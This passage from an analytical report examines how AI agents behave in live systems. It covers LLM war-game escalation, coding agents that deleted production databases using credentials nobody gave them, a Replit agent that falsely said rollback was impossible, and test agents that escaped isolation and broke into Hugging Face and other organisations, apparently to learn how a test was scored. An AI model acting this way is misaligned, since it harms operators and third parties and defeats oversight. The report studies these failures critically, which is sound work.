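The win counts exclude games in which a model played itself. Tactical weapons are smaller nuclear weapons meant for military targets, while a strategic strike would hit the enemy's homeland.

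GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between conditions. Without a deadline, it was restrained and lost every game against another model. When the scenario set a time limit, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won most of them. In one game it mostly held back for 18 turns, then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes on the nineteenth. Its opponent, Gemini, had just predicted a purely conventional attack, partly because GPT-5.2 had so often threatened more than it carried out. A supervisor who had approved the first 18 moves might well have made the same prediction.

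GPT-5.2 played only 12 games against other models. If deadlines made no difference and its six wins fell at random among those games, a split this uneven would occur about 6 percent of the time. The change in nuclear use, from 17 percent of games to all of them, is harder to attribute to luck. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the rest of the scenario. He suspects that safety training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that enough pressure can overcome this reluctance, but he concedes that an outsider cannot prove this.

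### Disputes over the nuclear results

News coverage focused on the finding that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that the most aggressive model chose tactical strikes on military facilities, or anything worse, in at most 11 percent of its actions. The figures can both be right because a game involved about 31 choices on average, counting both sides. If each choice carried an independent 9 percent chance of nuclear use, about 95 percent of games would include it at least once (1 − 0.91³¹ ≈ 0.95). The figure for whole games matters more when a decision cannot be reversed.

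The reply's criticism of the rules is stronger. Payne included random accidents to simulate mistakes and technical failures. Once a player took an action at the nuclear level, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe, never milder. Three sides reached all-out nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level and an accident raised it. Payne reports this himself, but some of his totals combine the accidents with the models' own choices.

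The scoring also favoured aggression, because the side that chose the more severe action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which Payne finds alarming, but under these rules a concession usually meant losing territory. The result is therefore weak evidence that models would refuse to compromise in a real crisis, and better evidence that they will pursue the goal a designer sets, even by extreme means. That should concern a company that gives an agent a sales target and a deadline.

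Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, make a different objection. They argue that war games exist to study human judgement, so a game between models provides data about models, not about how people would fight a nuclear war. They also find the escalation unsurprising, because models learn from published strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than how to back down. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. These points count against using Payne's games to predict wars between human leaders, but they do not make the models safer to consult, since a model that gives advice has learned from the same texts.

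A larger experiment, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), measured how much such advice varies. It asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts. Changing the country and the framing produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 percent for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models recommended these options most often when advising North Korea.

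All five answers were the same for only 43 percent of escalation prompts, and at least four were the same for 67 percent. A leader's adviser who asked the same question twice would often have received two different recommendations. Part of the disagreement comes from random sampling, because the team ran the models at temperature 1, and part may come from the order of the options, which the team shuffled each time.

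### Comparisons with human players

A high rate of escalation is hard to interpret without knowing what people would do in the same position. Payne summarises an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and did not respond realistically to differences in their opponents' characters. This is the most relevant human comparison for the war games, but the models it tested are now several generations old.

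The results also depend on which people the models are compared with. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six models and a group of business students the same briefings and the same menus of actions in four crisis simulations. Because the task was the same, any difference comes from the players. But students would not be in charge of a real emergency, and a model that matched them might still do worse than an experienced team.

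Heavy automation may encourage escalation even without language models. Rivera and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Emery, which found that war games with more automation were more likely to end with the use of nuclear weapons. One suggested reason is that computer models leave out considerations that are hard to quantify, such as the moral weight of killing. If so, part of the aggression in the newer games may come from reducing a crisis to a score.

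### What carries over to a real organisation

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention that they were in a simulation. But the countries were named after colours, which might lead a capable model to suspect a test. This could bias the results in either direction, because the model might behave better if it expects to be evaluated or take more risks if it treats the scenario as a game.

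The lack of real stakes affects people and models differently. A human player knows that nobody will die, so a war game may understate how cautious frightened leaders would be. Payne suggests that models lack this fear, in which case making the stakes real would change a person's behaviour more than a model's. Project Vend avoided part of the problem by using real goods and money, though the losses were trivial for a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic says it ran a real shop partly to encounter the variety of situations that simulations miss.

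Designers also decide what an agent can do. Payne's models could not stop the game to consult an ally. Jensen and colleagues offered five fixed answers in their escalation scenarios, although they tested a "none of the above" option on a sample. In the shared workplace, the agents could do almost anything to their own machines. Each result therefore depends on the permissions and rules as well as the model, and changing the rules can matter as much as changing the model.

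Simulated shops, offices and war games are also poor substitutes for power grids and hospitals. A shop can correct a wrong price within the hour, but a grid has to balance supply and demand every second, and a patient may not survive a wrong dose. An operator could run a more realistic test by replaying recorded faults in a simulator it already uses to train staff, with the agent holding the permissions it would have in service. Running each fault many times, and giving the same faults to staff, would show how often the agent does worse than they do and how bad its worst run is.

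## Case reports of agents that damaged or entered live systems

PocketOS is a small company that provides software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database and its recent backups in nine seconds. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Simulated shops and war games cannot cause this kind of harm, so reports of real incidents can add to the evidence from experiments, although nobody controlled the conditions and the people who write the reports often have something at stake.

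The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post that the company's founder, Jer Crane, published a little over 30 hours after the deletion. Crane saw the damage firsthand, but he was also blaming two suppliers and had contacted lawyers, so his description of events deserves more trust than how he assigns blame.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

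The agent was Cursor, a coding assistant, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it was doing a routine task in a staging environment (a test copy of the live system) when it found mismatched login details. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a kind of virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. This first failure was the model's, because nobody had asked it to delete anything and deleting a disk is a drastic response to a login problem.

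The agent needed a token to delete the volume. A token is a string of characters that identifies a program, much as a password identifies a person. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and he did not know that it could also be used to delete volumes. Railway offered no way to limit a token to one kind of operation or to the test copy.

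The model and the permissions both failed at this step. The agent used a credential that nobody had given it for this job. PocketOS had left that credential where the agent could read it, and Railway had made the credential far more powerful than its purpose required.

The agent then sent a single deletion command through Railway's API, the interface that lets programs give the service instructions. Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation or checking whether the volume held live data. The system worked as Railway had designed it, so the fault was in the design. An ordinary confirmation prompt might not have helped, because a program that can send a deletion command can usually confirm it too. Crane therefore calls for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself.

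The backups disappeared because Railway kept them on the volume they were meant to protect. Crane calls this misleading and argues that such copies protect against none of the failures that matter. He slightly overstates this, since a copy on the same disk can still reverse a bad edit. He also quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. PocketOS, Railway's customer, could have read the warning and kept a recent copy elsewhere, so it shares responsibility for this failure with Railway.

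### Differences between the reports

Crane says the agent was working in the test copy. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports instead that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure and had given it production-level access. The accounts may differ because Crane is describing the job he assigned and TechSpot the systems the agent could reach. If Crane is right that the agent found the token unaided, it moved from the test copy to the live system without anyone deciding to let it. PocketOS seems to have believed that it had not taken the risk of connecting an agent to its live database.

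Reports of the length of the disruption also differ. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage. Crane, however, gave 30 hours as the time that had passed without Railway being able to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then he had restored a three-month-old backup, and his customers were working again with large gaps in their records. Techzine, which draws on Computing's report, reports only that disruptions lasted for hours.

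Sources disagree more about whether the data was recovered. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that PocketOS restored a partial backup but significant gaps remained, and Techzine reports that the company could not fully recover the data from recent months. But The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* says the data "was eventually recovered". According to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, Railway reported a recovery and said it had changed its software to delay deletions.

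These accounts are consistent if Railway recovered the data after Crane wrote his post and the gloomier articles repeat what he knew that weekend. The permanent loss was therefore probably much smaller than the first headlines implied, though The Verge does not specify whether Railway recovered every record.

By the time the data was recovered, Crane had already spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system was still billing his newest customers, but they were missing from the restored database, and he expected the mismatch to take weeks to fix. The rental firms could work by hand only because other companies' systems happened to hold copies of the same information.

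### How the failures combined

Most of the data would have survived if the agent had stopped to ask, if the token had covered only web addresses, if Railway had required a person's approval, or if a fresh backup had existed elsewhere. Because the loss happened only with all four faults present, assigning each one a percentage of it makes little sense.

However, the agent's decision was a single event, while the broad token, the unguarded command and the badly placed backups were there every day. If an agent attempts a deletion that nobody asked for in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and the other gaps are always open, a company running 50 tasks a day loses its data about once every 200 days. A model that made the attempt a tenth as often would extend that to about five and a half years. Keeping the original model but adding a separate backup that worked 99 times out of 100 would extend it to about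 55 years. These numbers are invented, but they show why an operator may gain more from closing a permanent gap than from buying a better model.

The model's behavior also mattered. Crane's token had apparently sat in its file without causing harm, and an employee with a login problem would probably not have searched unrelated files for a credential and then used it to delete a disk. An agent that tries many routes to its goal is more likely to find one its operator forgot to close. The incident fits the third and fourth steps of the argument about fragile institutions, since an error in a test copy grew into a large one because nothing around it could contain it.

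The incident is weaker evidence for the first step, that agents are hard to predict in a single case. Crane was surprised, but someone would have to rebuild the situation and run the same task many times to learn whether the error was erratic or systematic. The operator could hardly have foreseen the error if the agent deleted the volume in only one run out of 100, but if it did so in 90, a short trial would have exposed the problem and the fault would lie more with the testing.

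### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent said it had guessed instead of checking and had broken every principle it was given. Crane presents this reply as the agent's testimony, and Live Science took its headline, *'I violated every principle I was given'*, from the reply.

The model wrote this reply, like all its output, by continuing the text it was given. That text presumably included a record of the deletion, a set of rules and a demand for an explanation, so an apology listing the broken rules was a likely continuation. Another copy of the model that had never touched the database would probably write something similar if given the same record. The Verge advises readers to be skeptical of the details, because some come from the chatbot's account of itself.

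Parts of the reply can be checked. Railway's logs could confirm which command arrived and with which token, and the conversation would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion. But no log can confirm that the agent "guessed" the command would affect only the test copy, and the model may have produced the command without making any such guess. Text that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, though it can also omit what determined the choice.

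Accepting the confession could also lead an operator to fix the wrong problem. One rule quoted in the reply forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a disk through Railway's API does not involve git. Crane concludes that the agent ignored its safety rules, but the deletion fell outside this rule's wording, though surely not its spirit. The rule may have been too narrow, which would call for a different remedy than if the agent had disregarded it.

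In a similar case in July 2025, a coding agent sold by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no more changes. The agent then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones, which amounts to admitting that the infrastructure had failed as well as the model.

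### Amazon's outage and a personal website

In December 2025, engineers in Amazon's cloud division let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. According to press reports, the agent chose to delete the environment and rebuild it, and a service that shows customers their costs was down for about 13 hours. Amazon blames user error. It says that an engineer's role had broader permissions than anyone had intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any other developer tool or by hand.

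Amazon may be right about the permissions, but the outage required both the agent's decision to delete and a role that allowed it, so an investigator without a stake would have to list both causes. Amazon sells Kiro and points to the access settings, while Crane, a customer of Cursor and Railway, points to the vendors. Each names a real cause that lies with someone else, or at least outside the product being sold.

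Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), retells a developer's Reddit post about a smaller case from July 2026. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands by itself. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The comparison needs a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that the software empties before it begins. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead, so the software emptied the live database.

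All 22 tables were reset within minutes. The reset erased users, reviews and nearly 130 entries describing software tools. Two tables vanished because the old files the software used to rebuild the structure did not include them. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources, but the site still needed rebuilding.

The agent reported the damage without waiting for the developer to find it. That report was a useful alert, but the explanation rests on what the command does, which anyone can check by running the same comparison on a test system and looking at the shadow database afterward. The command's name suggests that it only inspects, so a reviewer looking for words like "delete" might have approved it. Both this agent and the PocketOS agent treated a live system as disposable, although this developer had knowingly granted the access that the PocketOS agent found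 for itself, and this agent used a newer model.

A Reddit post is weak evidence, and nobody independent seems to have examined the site. Claude Opus 5 may still be more careful than the older model, since one failure by each is compatible with very different failure rates.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The rental firms and the people waiting for their cars depended on another company that had deployed an agent, but they had at least chosen that company. In the summer of 2026, agents harmed organisations that had no dealings with them.

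Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. By OpenAI's account, a break-in there lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The attack first looked like the work of human hackers, according to *Banky se obávají AI agentů. I svých vlastních* ("Banks fear AI agents, even their own"), an article from the Czech public broadcaster's ČT24. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents, which it had been running in a cybersecurity test, had probably carried out the attack. It then moved to contain them and later acknowledged other victims.

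A week thus passed between the end of the attack and its attribution. The victim could see that someone had entered its systems, but OpenAI held the records that would identify the intruder and apparently had not noticed what they contained. When an agent damages its own operator's database, the operator can usually see both the damage and the agent's log. Here that information was split between two organisations, which makes detection slower, and the harmed organisation has no way to shut the agent down.

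METR, the organisation that measures models' time horizons, published an independent investigation in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR and ČT24 both link the attack on Hugging Face to the test the agents were taking, but they differ on its purpose. ČT24 repeats the explanation that OpenAI's system was looking for the test answers, while METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. METR's account deserves more weight because its investigators examined the agents' reasoning and behaviour, whereas the broadcaster gives only a short summary.

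This incident fits the four-step argument less well than PocketOS does. No institution had put these agents in charge of a live system, and 700 agents working towards the same end for days were hardly erratic. They are closer to the paperclip maximiser, although their objective was a test score and OpenAI could still stop them. The incident adds to the third step of the argument that even a hospital or bank that refuses to use agents needs to be able to notice what other people's agents do and repair any damage.

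### Other intrusions by agents under test

ČT24 counts one other incident as comparably serious. OpenAI's agents also gained access to an Australian government portal that holds statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Access to this portal does not establish that the agents read patients' files or changed their payments. But the public body had no part in OpenAI's work and was exposed only because the agents could reach its portal.

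Reported incidents also involve developers other than OpenAI. ČT24 reports that Anthropic has published four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authority, and that Google has confirmed that a Gemini model reached the systems of three companies during a security evaluation in May. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its first three cases on 30 July and that the misconfigured evaluations went back to April. More than three months may therefore have passed between some of the breaches and their public disclosure.

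All these developers employ AI safety specialists and were testing for dangerous behaviour at the time, which suggests that well-staffed institutions can also lose track of their agents. However, the cases are unrepresentative, because a test of hacking skill encourages behaviour that an agent answering customers' emails is unlikely to show.

Isolation worked in at least one test. The Canadian AI company Cohere found that a Qwen model, developed in China, tried to connect to a server in China during a security test. Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America’s Cyber Defenses* (2026) relays Cohere's statement that the attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection. The model's action was unauthorised, as at Hugging Face, but here the model lacked the access to complete it.

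### "Rogue AI" in American banks

US senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds listed four developments, including the Qwen test, in a letter to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and chair of the White House task force on AI. News reports of 18 November 2026 summarised another of the four as "rogue AI disrupting banking services", a phrase that Freedom Bunker repeats. If agents had brought down services at American banks, that would be the most important case so far of the danger described in the four-step argument.

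The senators made a narrower claim in their letter of 17 November, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published. They wrote that major banks are dealing with unauthorised agents that have accessed customers' accounts, and that in some instances a bank cannot tell whether an agent is working for the customer or is "a rogue actor". They did not mention any disruption of services in that passage, but said banks worry that agents could start transactions without proper authority.

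Greig and Smalley (2026) trace the senators' point to an article published almost four weeks earlier, in *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*. That article, Mills's *Scoop* (2026) for Axios, reported that several of the largest US banks were hurrying to contain the risks from unvetted agents in customers' accounts. Mills said in an interview for CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that the agents were not hacking accounts or emptying them. In many cases, she explained, customers had given an agent their username and password, which breaks the bank's terms of service.

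Much of the confusion comes from the word "unauthorised", which can describe an agent that a customer has authorised but the bank has not. Most of the reported activity was of this kind. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, stressed this distinction and said such use is in no way a cyberattack. Mills described agents that banks had not approved. The senators then referred to agents that might be rogue, and journalists later reported that rogue AI had disrupted services.

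Some of the evidence concerns agents that went beyond their users' wishes. Mills told CBS News of an AI that phoned a bank to complain without first consulting the account holder, and of actions that appeared to lack the customer's approval. Bank executives called the problem "horrifying" in her report, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Pause AI Now!' Sanders Says*. These descriptions are anonymous, and an outsider can't easily tell whether an agent exceeded its instructions or the customer gave vague ones. The banks' own statements also conflict. Axios listed Morgan Stanley among the banks racing to contain the risk, but a Morgan Stanley spokesperson told CBS News that the bank had seen no unauthorised agent activity on its platforms.

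Later in November, Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* cited banking and industry sources who said that no bank had so far been affected by incidents like the one at Hugging Face. These sources were also anonymous and had reason to reassure the public. Still, two accounts by reporters who spoke to the banks suggest the same thing, and neither supports the claim that rogue AI interrupted a banking service.

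An institution can have AI agents acting on its live systems without having adopted any. A bank customer who wants help with a budget might give an agent their password, which usually carries all of the customer's permissions, so the agent may also be able to move money. The bank did not choose the agent, has not tested it and may be unable to recognise it.

### The outages of November 2026

The senators' letter came out during a run of technical failures, which made the story of rogue AI more believable. CBS News' *Outage after outage* lists problems starting on 12 November at Microsoft, United Airlines, Apple, the broker Charles Schwab, the hotel company Marriott, banking services and the classified network of the National Security Agency. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all takeoffs across the United States.

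On 16 November, Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, passed on a theory linking the outages to AI, which he had heard from someone in the technology industry whom he would not name. According to the theory, AI that writes code repairs one part of an old system, each repair forces changes elsewhere, and the system is overwhelmed by work it was never built to handle so quickly. Mullin said this made sense to him. It resembles what Charles Perrow's theory of accidents would predict for a complex, tightly coupled system, but Freedom Bunker's report of Mullin's remarks contains no evidence that it happened. The next day, the department officially attributed the outages to ageing computer systems in need of upgrades, not to cyberattacks.

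The explanations for the separate failures are more specific:

| Outage | Stated cause |
|---|---|
| FAA ground stop | Work to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable in Arkansas flooded an older system with data |
| Microsoft | A problem during an earlier upgrade of network capacity |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| Apple | An internal update |

The Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, said that there was "no possible way" the FAA's AI planning platform had played a role in the ground stop. MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* reports that he told a Senate hearing on 2 December that the cause was an improperly configured router. This fits the earlier account, since a badly configured router could well flood a network. Microsoft also denied that AI had caused its outage. The companies and agencies have logs that outsiders lack, but they also have reasons to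 prefer a mundane explanation. An explanation such as "a software bug" leaves open whether a person or an AI wrote the software.

Clayton told members of Congress that these were separate outages linked to maintenance and technical changes. ABC News asked outside experts about the outages in *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, published by WSB Radio. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University was fairly confident that the rush to repair newly found security flaws explained most of the failures. Vasant Dhar of New York University said nobody had yet fully explained them. Dhar's caution seems right for the series as a whole, although the evidence on the ground stop is fairly detailed.

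AI may still have contributed indirectly. Clayton, whom Greig and Smalley quote, said that defenders with AI scanners are discovering flaws faster than ever, so many institutions are immediately taking systems down to patch them, and some do not come back as expected. Arun Sundararajan, also of New York University, pointed out that detection of flaws has improved dramatically but correction has not sped up to match. If this account is right, the AI found flaws but controlled nothing, and people under pressure broke the systems while fixing them. The weakness was the institutions' limited capacity to make changes safely, so the case fits the third step of the argument but not the second.

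### From one case to a rate

One incident is enough to show that a failure is possible, as the breaches in the shared workplace did. When Crane reported the deletion to Railway's chief executive, the executive replied, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Evals are tests of a system's behaviour, and Railway's had missed a path from a web-address token to the loss of a whole database. After the case revealed that path, other customers could look for it in their own systems.

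To estimate from case reports how often agents fail, we need to know how many tasks they performed and what share of their failures became public. Suppose journalists have covered 20 database deletions and one in ten becomes public, so that there were 200 in total. That would be one deletion per 50,000 tasks if agents performed ten million comparable tasks in that time, or one per five million if they performed a billion.

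The number of failures depends on what is counted. The Hugging Face case is one incident if the unit is the break-in, or 700 if it is each agent that took part. Those agents shared messages and a test, so their failures were far from independent. Repeated coverage also inflates the count, because a dozen articles about PocketOS rely largely on one founder's post.

Case reports also over-represent failures that ended badly. If 100 agents each deleted a different company's live database, 90 of the companies might restore it from a separate backup within the hour and tell nobody, while the other ten lost their data and complained in public. Someone who read only those ten complaints would conclude that organisations cannot undo agents' errors, even though most of them did, and the third step of the argument would look much stronger than it was.

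Case reports may also understate the problem, because they favor failures that are easy to notice. People notice a missing database or a confession with swear words in it within minutes. An agent that enters a slightly wrong figure in one record out of a hundred makes no headlines and may draw no complaints. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised false debts for more than four years, even though its victims received letters about them.

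## How much control critical services have handed over

We cannot calculate a failure rate from reports of agents' failures without knowing how many agents have control over live systems. Figures on "AI in infrastructure" rarely include that number, because they often count language-model agents together with forecasting models and decades-old control software.

### Five kinds of software called AI

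*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts the systems that governments call AI into five classes. The table applies these classes to an imaginary water company.

| Class | How it reaches a result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | Follows rules that people wrote | Starts a pump when a tank falls below two metres |
| Glass-box | Learns a rule from data that people can read | Ranks pipes by their risk of bursting, using a short scorecard |
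| Black-box | Learns a pattern too complicated for people to read | Forecasts tomorrow's demand |
| General-purpose | Uses a model trained for many tasks | Summarises the night's alarms for an engineer |
| Agentic | Connects such a model to tools | Reads the alarms and changes the pump schedule |

A system's class does not determine how much control it has. The pump rule completely controls the pump, but an engineer can predict what it will do. The alarm summary is much harder to predict and controls nothing, as long as the engineer also looks at the alarms.

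Researchers often blur these classes. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers on AI in government and found that in 31 percent of them, researchers justified their work by pointing to a different kind of system from the one they studied. In about 41 percent, they drew conclusions broader than their system could support. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, belongs in the hand-coded class.

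Policy groups also blur the distinction between systems that act alone and systems that advise. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that US government, defence and infrastructure are rapidly adopting AI systems that act without human oversight "or produce the primary basis for federal decision-making". This description covers both a program that stops a benefit payment by itself and one that writes a memo for the official who decides. The warning may be correct, but we can't use it to work out how many systems act alone.

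### Power and water

Electricity and water companies gave machines control of physical equipment long before language models existed. Protective relays disconnect a faulty power line in a fraction of a second, faster than any person could. Controllers in water plants open and close valves according to fixed rules, which engineers can test one by one.

Critical services adopted machine learning later, mostly for forecasting and monitoring. HSToday describes utilities that use it to predict demand and security teams that use it to detect intrusions. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* describes a wider range of uses. Operators use AI in dashboards that sit on top of their control systems, in real-time load management and, recently, in multi-agent tools that support decisions. Many began with office assistants such as Microsoft Copilot, then applied AI to alerts and to interpreting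 data from power plants and water treatment works.

Load management comes closest to control in this list, while the agents fall under decision support. But advice can turn into control without any change to the model. Suppose a model forecasts demand of 9,500 megawatts and actual demand is 10,000. If an engineer reviews the forecast before scheduling power stations, she may notice that it ignores a cold front. If software schedules the stations directly from the forecast, the model's output in effect controls the schedule. The grid is then left 500 megawatts short, and the operator has to cover the gap from reserves.

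Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI in physical infrastructure copes with uncertainty that resembles its training data but struggles with crises and cascading failures. They recommend that AI act alone only within set bounds, under one of four modes of human oversight. The choice of mode depends on how complex and risky the task is and how severe a failure would be.

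If they are right, a year of good results may show little about how a system would perform in a crisis, because most years do not include one.

### Carnegie's case for acting early

In a Carnegie study published on 3 December 2026, Pendleton and colleagues argue that US infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. They say AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, while few guardrails have emerged.

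They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities gradually connected their systems to the internet, and utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The comparison fits because each connection was useful and the security problems came later. It also counts against the most alarming forecasts, since utilities kept supplying power and water despite decades of weak security.

AI and infrastructure also depend on each other. An AI system that helps to run the grid needs data centres, which need electricity, water and telecommunications. After a large blackout, engineers might want the system's help to restore power while its data centre is using up its backup generator fuel. A utility that can restart the grid by hand avoids this problem, but Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace the people who could do so. They also note that a handful of companies supply the technology.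 They gave a similar warning about cloud computing in a January 2024 paper, and they regard several large cloud outages since then as confirmation.

They want to apply established methods for reducing the risks of new technology to AI in critical infrastructure now, before it becomes too expensive to reverse course. They address federal and state governments as well as businesses. They argue that current investment in AI is large enough to cover the extra cost of resilience. That seems plausible for the companies that build data centres, but a small-town water company receives none of that investment and would need another source of money.

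In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky, who also co-wrote the study, calls on the United States to map, harden and stress-test the systems that AI relies on, so that a failure in one part does not spread to the rest. A stress test could be as simple as switching off the AI supplier's connection for an hour and recording which services stop.

Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, reaches much the same conclusion as the Carnegie study. He writes that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are monitoring the security of their operating equipment. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for such equipment, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but he also sees more industrial networks than most observers do.

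Pendleton and colleagues claim that critical services are adopting AI faster than they are adding safeguards. A regulator could test this by counting, each year, the control rooms that rely on an AI system and those that have practised working without it. If the gap between the two numbers grew, the claim would be right.

### Banks and markets

Banks have clearly handed some decisions to fraud systems, which approve, decline or hold payments, usually before any employee could look at them. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes how such a system chains together identity checks, device checks and a model that scores the risk. Banks increasingly use language models to summarise suspicious cases or sort them for investigators, but the scoring model generally uses older machine learning methods.

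The system's cut-off for declining a payment depends on the loss from approving a fraud (F) and the harm from declining an honest customer (H). If a payment has probability p of being fraudulent, declining it makes sense when p × F is greater than (1 − p) × H, or when p is above H/(F + H). If a fraud costs the bank $200 and the bank puts the harm from a wrongly declined payment at $10, the system will decline anything with more than a 4.8 percent chance of fraud. If the true harm to the customer is $50, the cut-off should be 20 percent, and the bank should have approved every payment between the two figures.

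Aldridge and Krawciw argue that banks rarely estimate harm to customers as carefully as their own losses, because their accounts record fraud but not customers insulted by a wrong decline. They also warn that wrong declines may fall mainly on people from particular areas or with particular kinds of name. A manager who lets a supplier decide how to weigh customer harm against fraud losses has delegated more here than one who lets software apply that weighting.

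Aldridge and Krawciw's main example is a fund that trades on the news. A language model from an outside supplier turns each article into a list of numbers (an embedding). The fund's own software removes the part of these numbers that ordinary facts about each company already explain, predicts returns from the rest, and chooses how much of each stock to hold.

The fund in this example is hypothetical, but Didisheim and colleagues built its strategy and tested it with several language models. Replacing a small academic model with an industrial-scale one roughly doubled the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk. A fund whose supplier quietly changed the model might therefore end up running a very different strategy, even though the fund's code had not changed and every part still worked as described.

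This language model reads text and produces numbers, but a conventional formula decides the trades, so the model is not an agent. The case is good evidence that a firm can depend on a component it does not control, but it does not show that firms have put agents in charge of portfolios.

A fund can measure the damage from bad predictions without seeing inside the supplier's model. Suppose holding x shares with return r is worth rx − x²/2, where the last term is a penalty for risk. The best holding is x = r, so a fund that trusts a prediction of 3 will hold 3. If the actual return is 1, that holding is worth −1.5, while holding 1 would have been worth 0.5. The shortfall of 2 is half the square of the prediction error. Aldridge and Krawciw call this shortfall regret and give a general formula for larger portfolios.

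Firms can tell from regret that predictions have become worse, but not whether the supplier or the market changed. Aldridge and Krawciw therefore want firms to log the supplier's model version for every prediction. Where the supplier also makes the decision, as in some fraud systems, they want firms to have the right to rerun the same version on altered inputs. In one of their simulations, a monitor that could do this detected a change after seven periods, compared with 55 for one that could not. Across many variations, the advantage was smaller, about threefold.

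Aldridge and Krawciw report that 88 percent of finance professionals in an informal LinkedIn poll from May 2026 had no working framework for governing agents. This is weak evidence about the industry's readiness, because people chose whether to respond. No respondent said they were unaware of agents in their "institution or industry". Aldridge and Krawciw take this to mean that nearly all knew of agents in their own firm, but a respondent who had only read about agents at a rival would have given the same answer.

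Their review of regulatory filings is better evidence. Among 100 of the largest US money managers, 75 disclosed some use of AI, and 24 of those 75 disclosed a formal policy for governing it. Some firms may have policies they did not disclose, and "some use of AI" could mean anything from a chatbot to automated trading. The filings suggest that formal governance lags behind use, but they do not show how much control firms have given to AI.

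Aldridge and Krawciw also simulate two funds that follow the same public news. The chance that both lose money in the same period rises from 39.2 percent in calm markets to 79.3 percent under stress. Aldridge and Krawciw chose the settings to produce these figures, and they also assumed that each fund's own chance of a loss rises from 60 to 85 percent. Two unrelated funds with those odds would both lose money 36 percent of the time in calm markets (0.6²) and 72 percent under stress (0.85²). Most of the increase therefore comes from assuming worse markets, and a small part from the shared news.

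### Hospitals and armed forces

In these accounts, hospitals mostly use AI for advice. Pendleton and colleagues list better diagnosis among the visible benefits of AI, and OpenMined mentions tools that interpret healthcare data for staff. Advice can still determine a patient's treatment when staff are short of time. Suppose a program ranks 200 scans by urgency and a radiologist can read 50 a day. Although the radiologist makes every diagnosis, the ranking determines who waits, and a patient ranked 180th waits until the fourth day.

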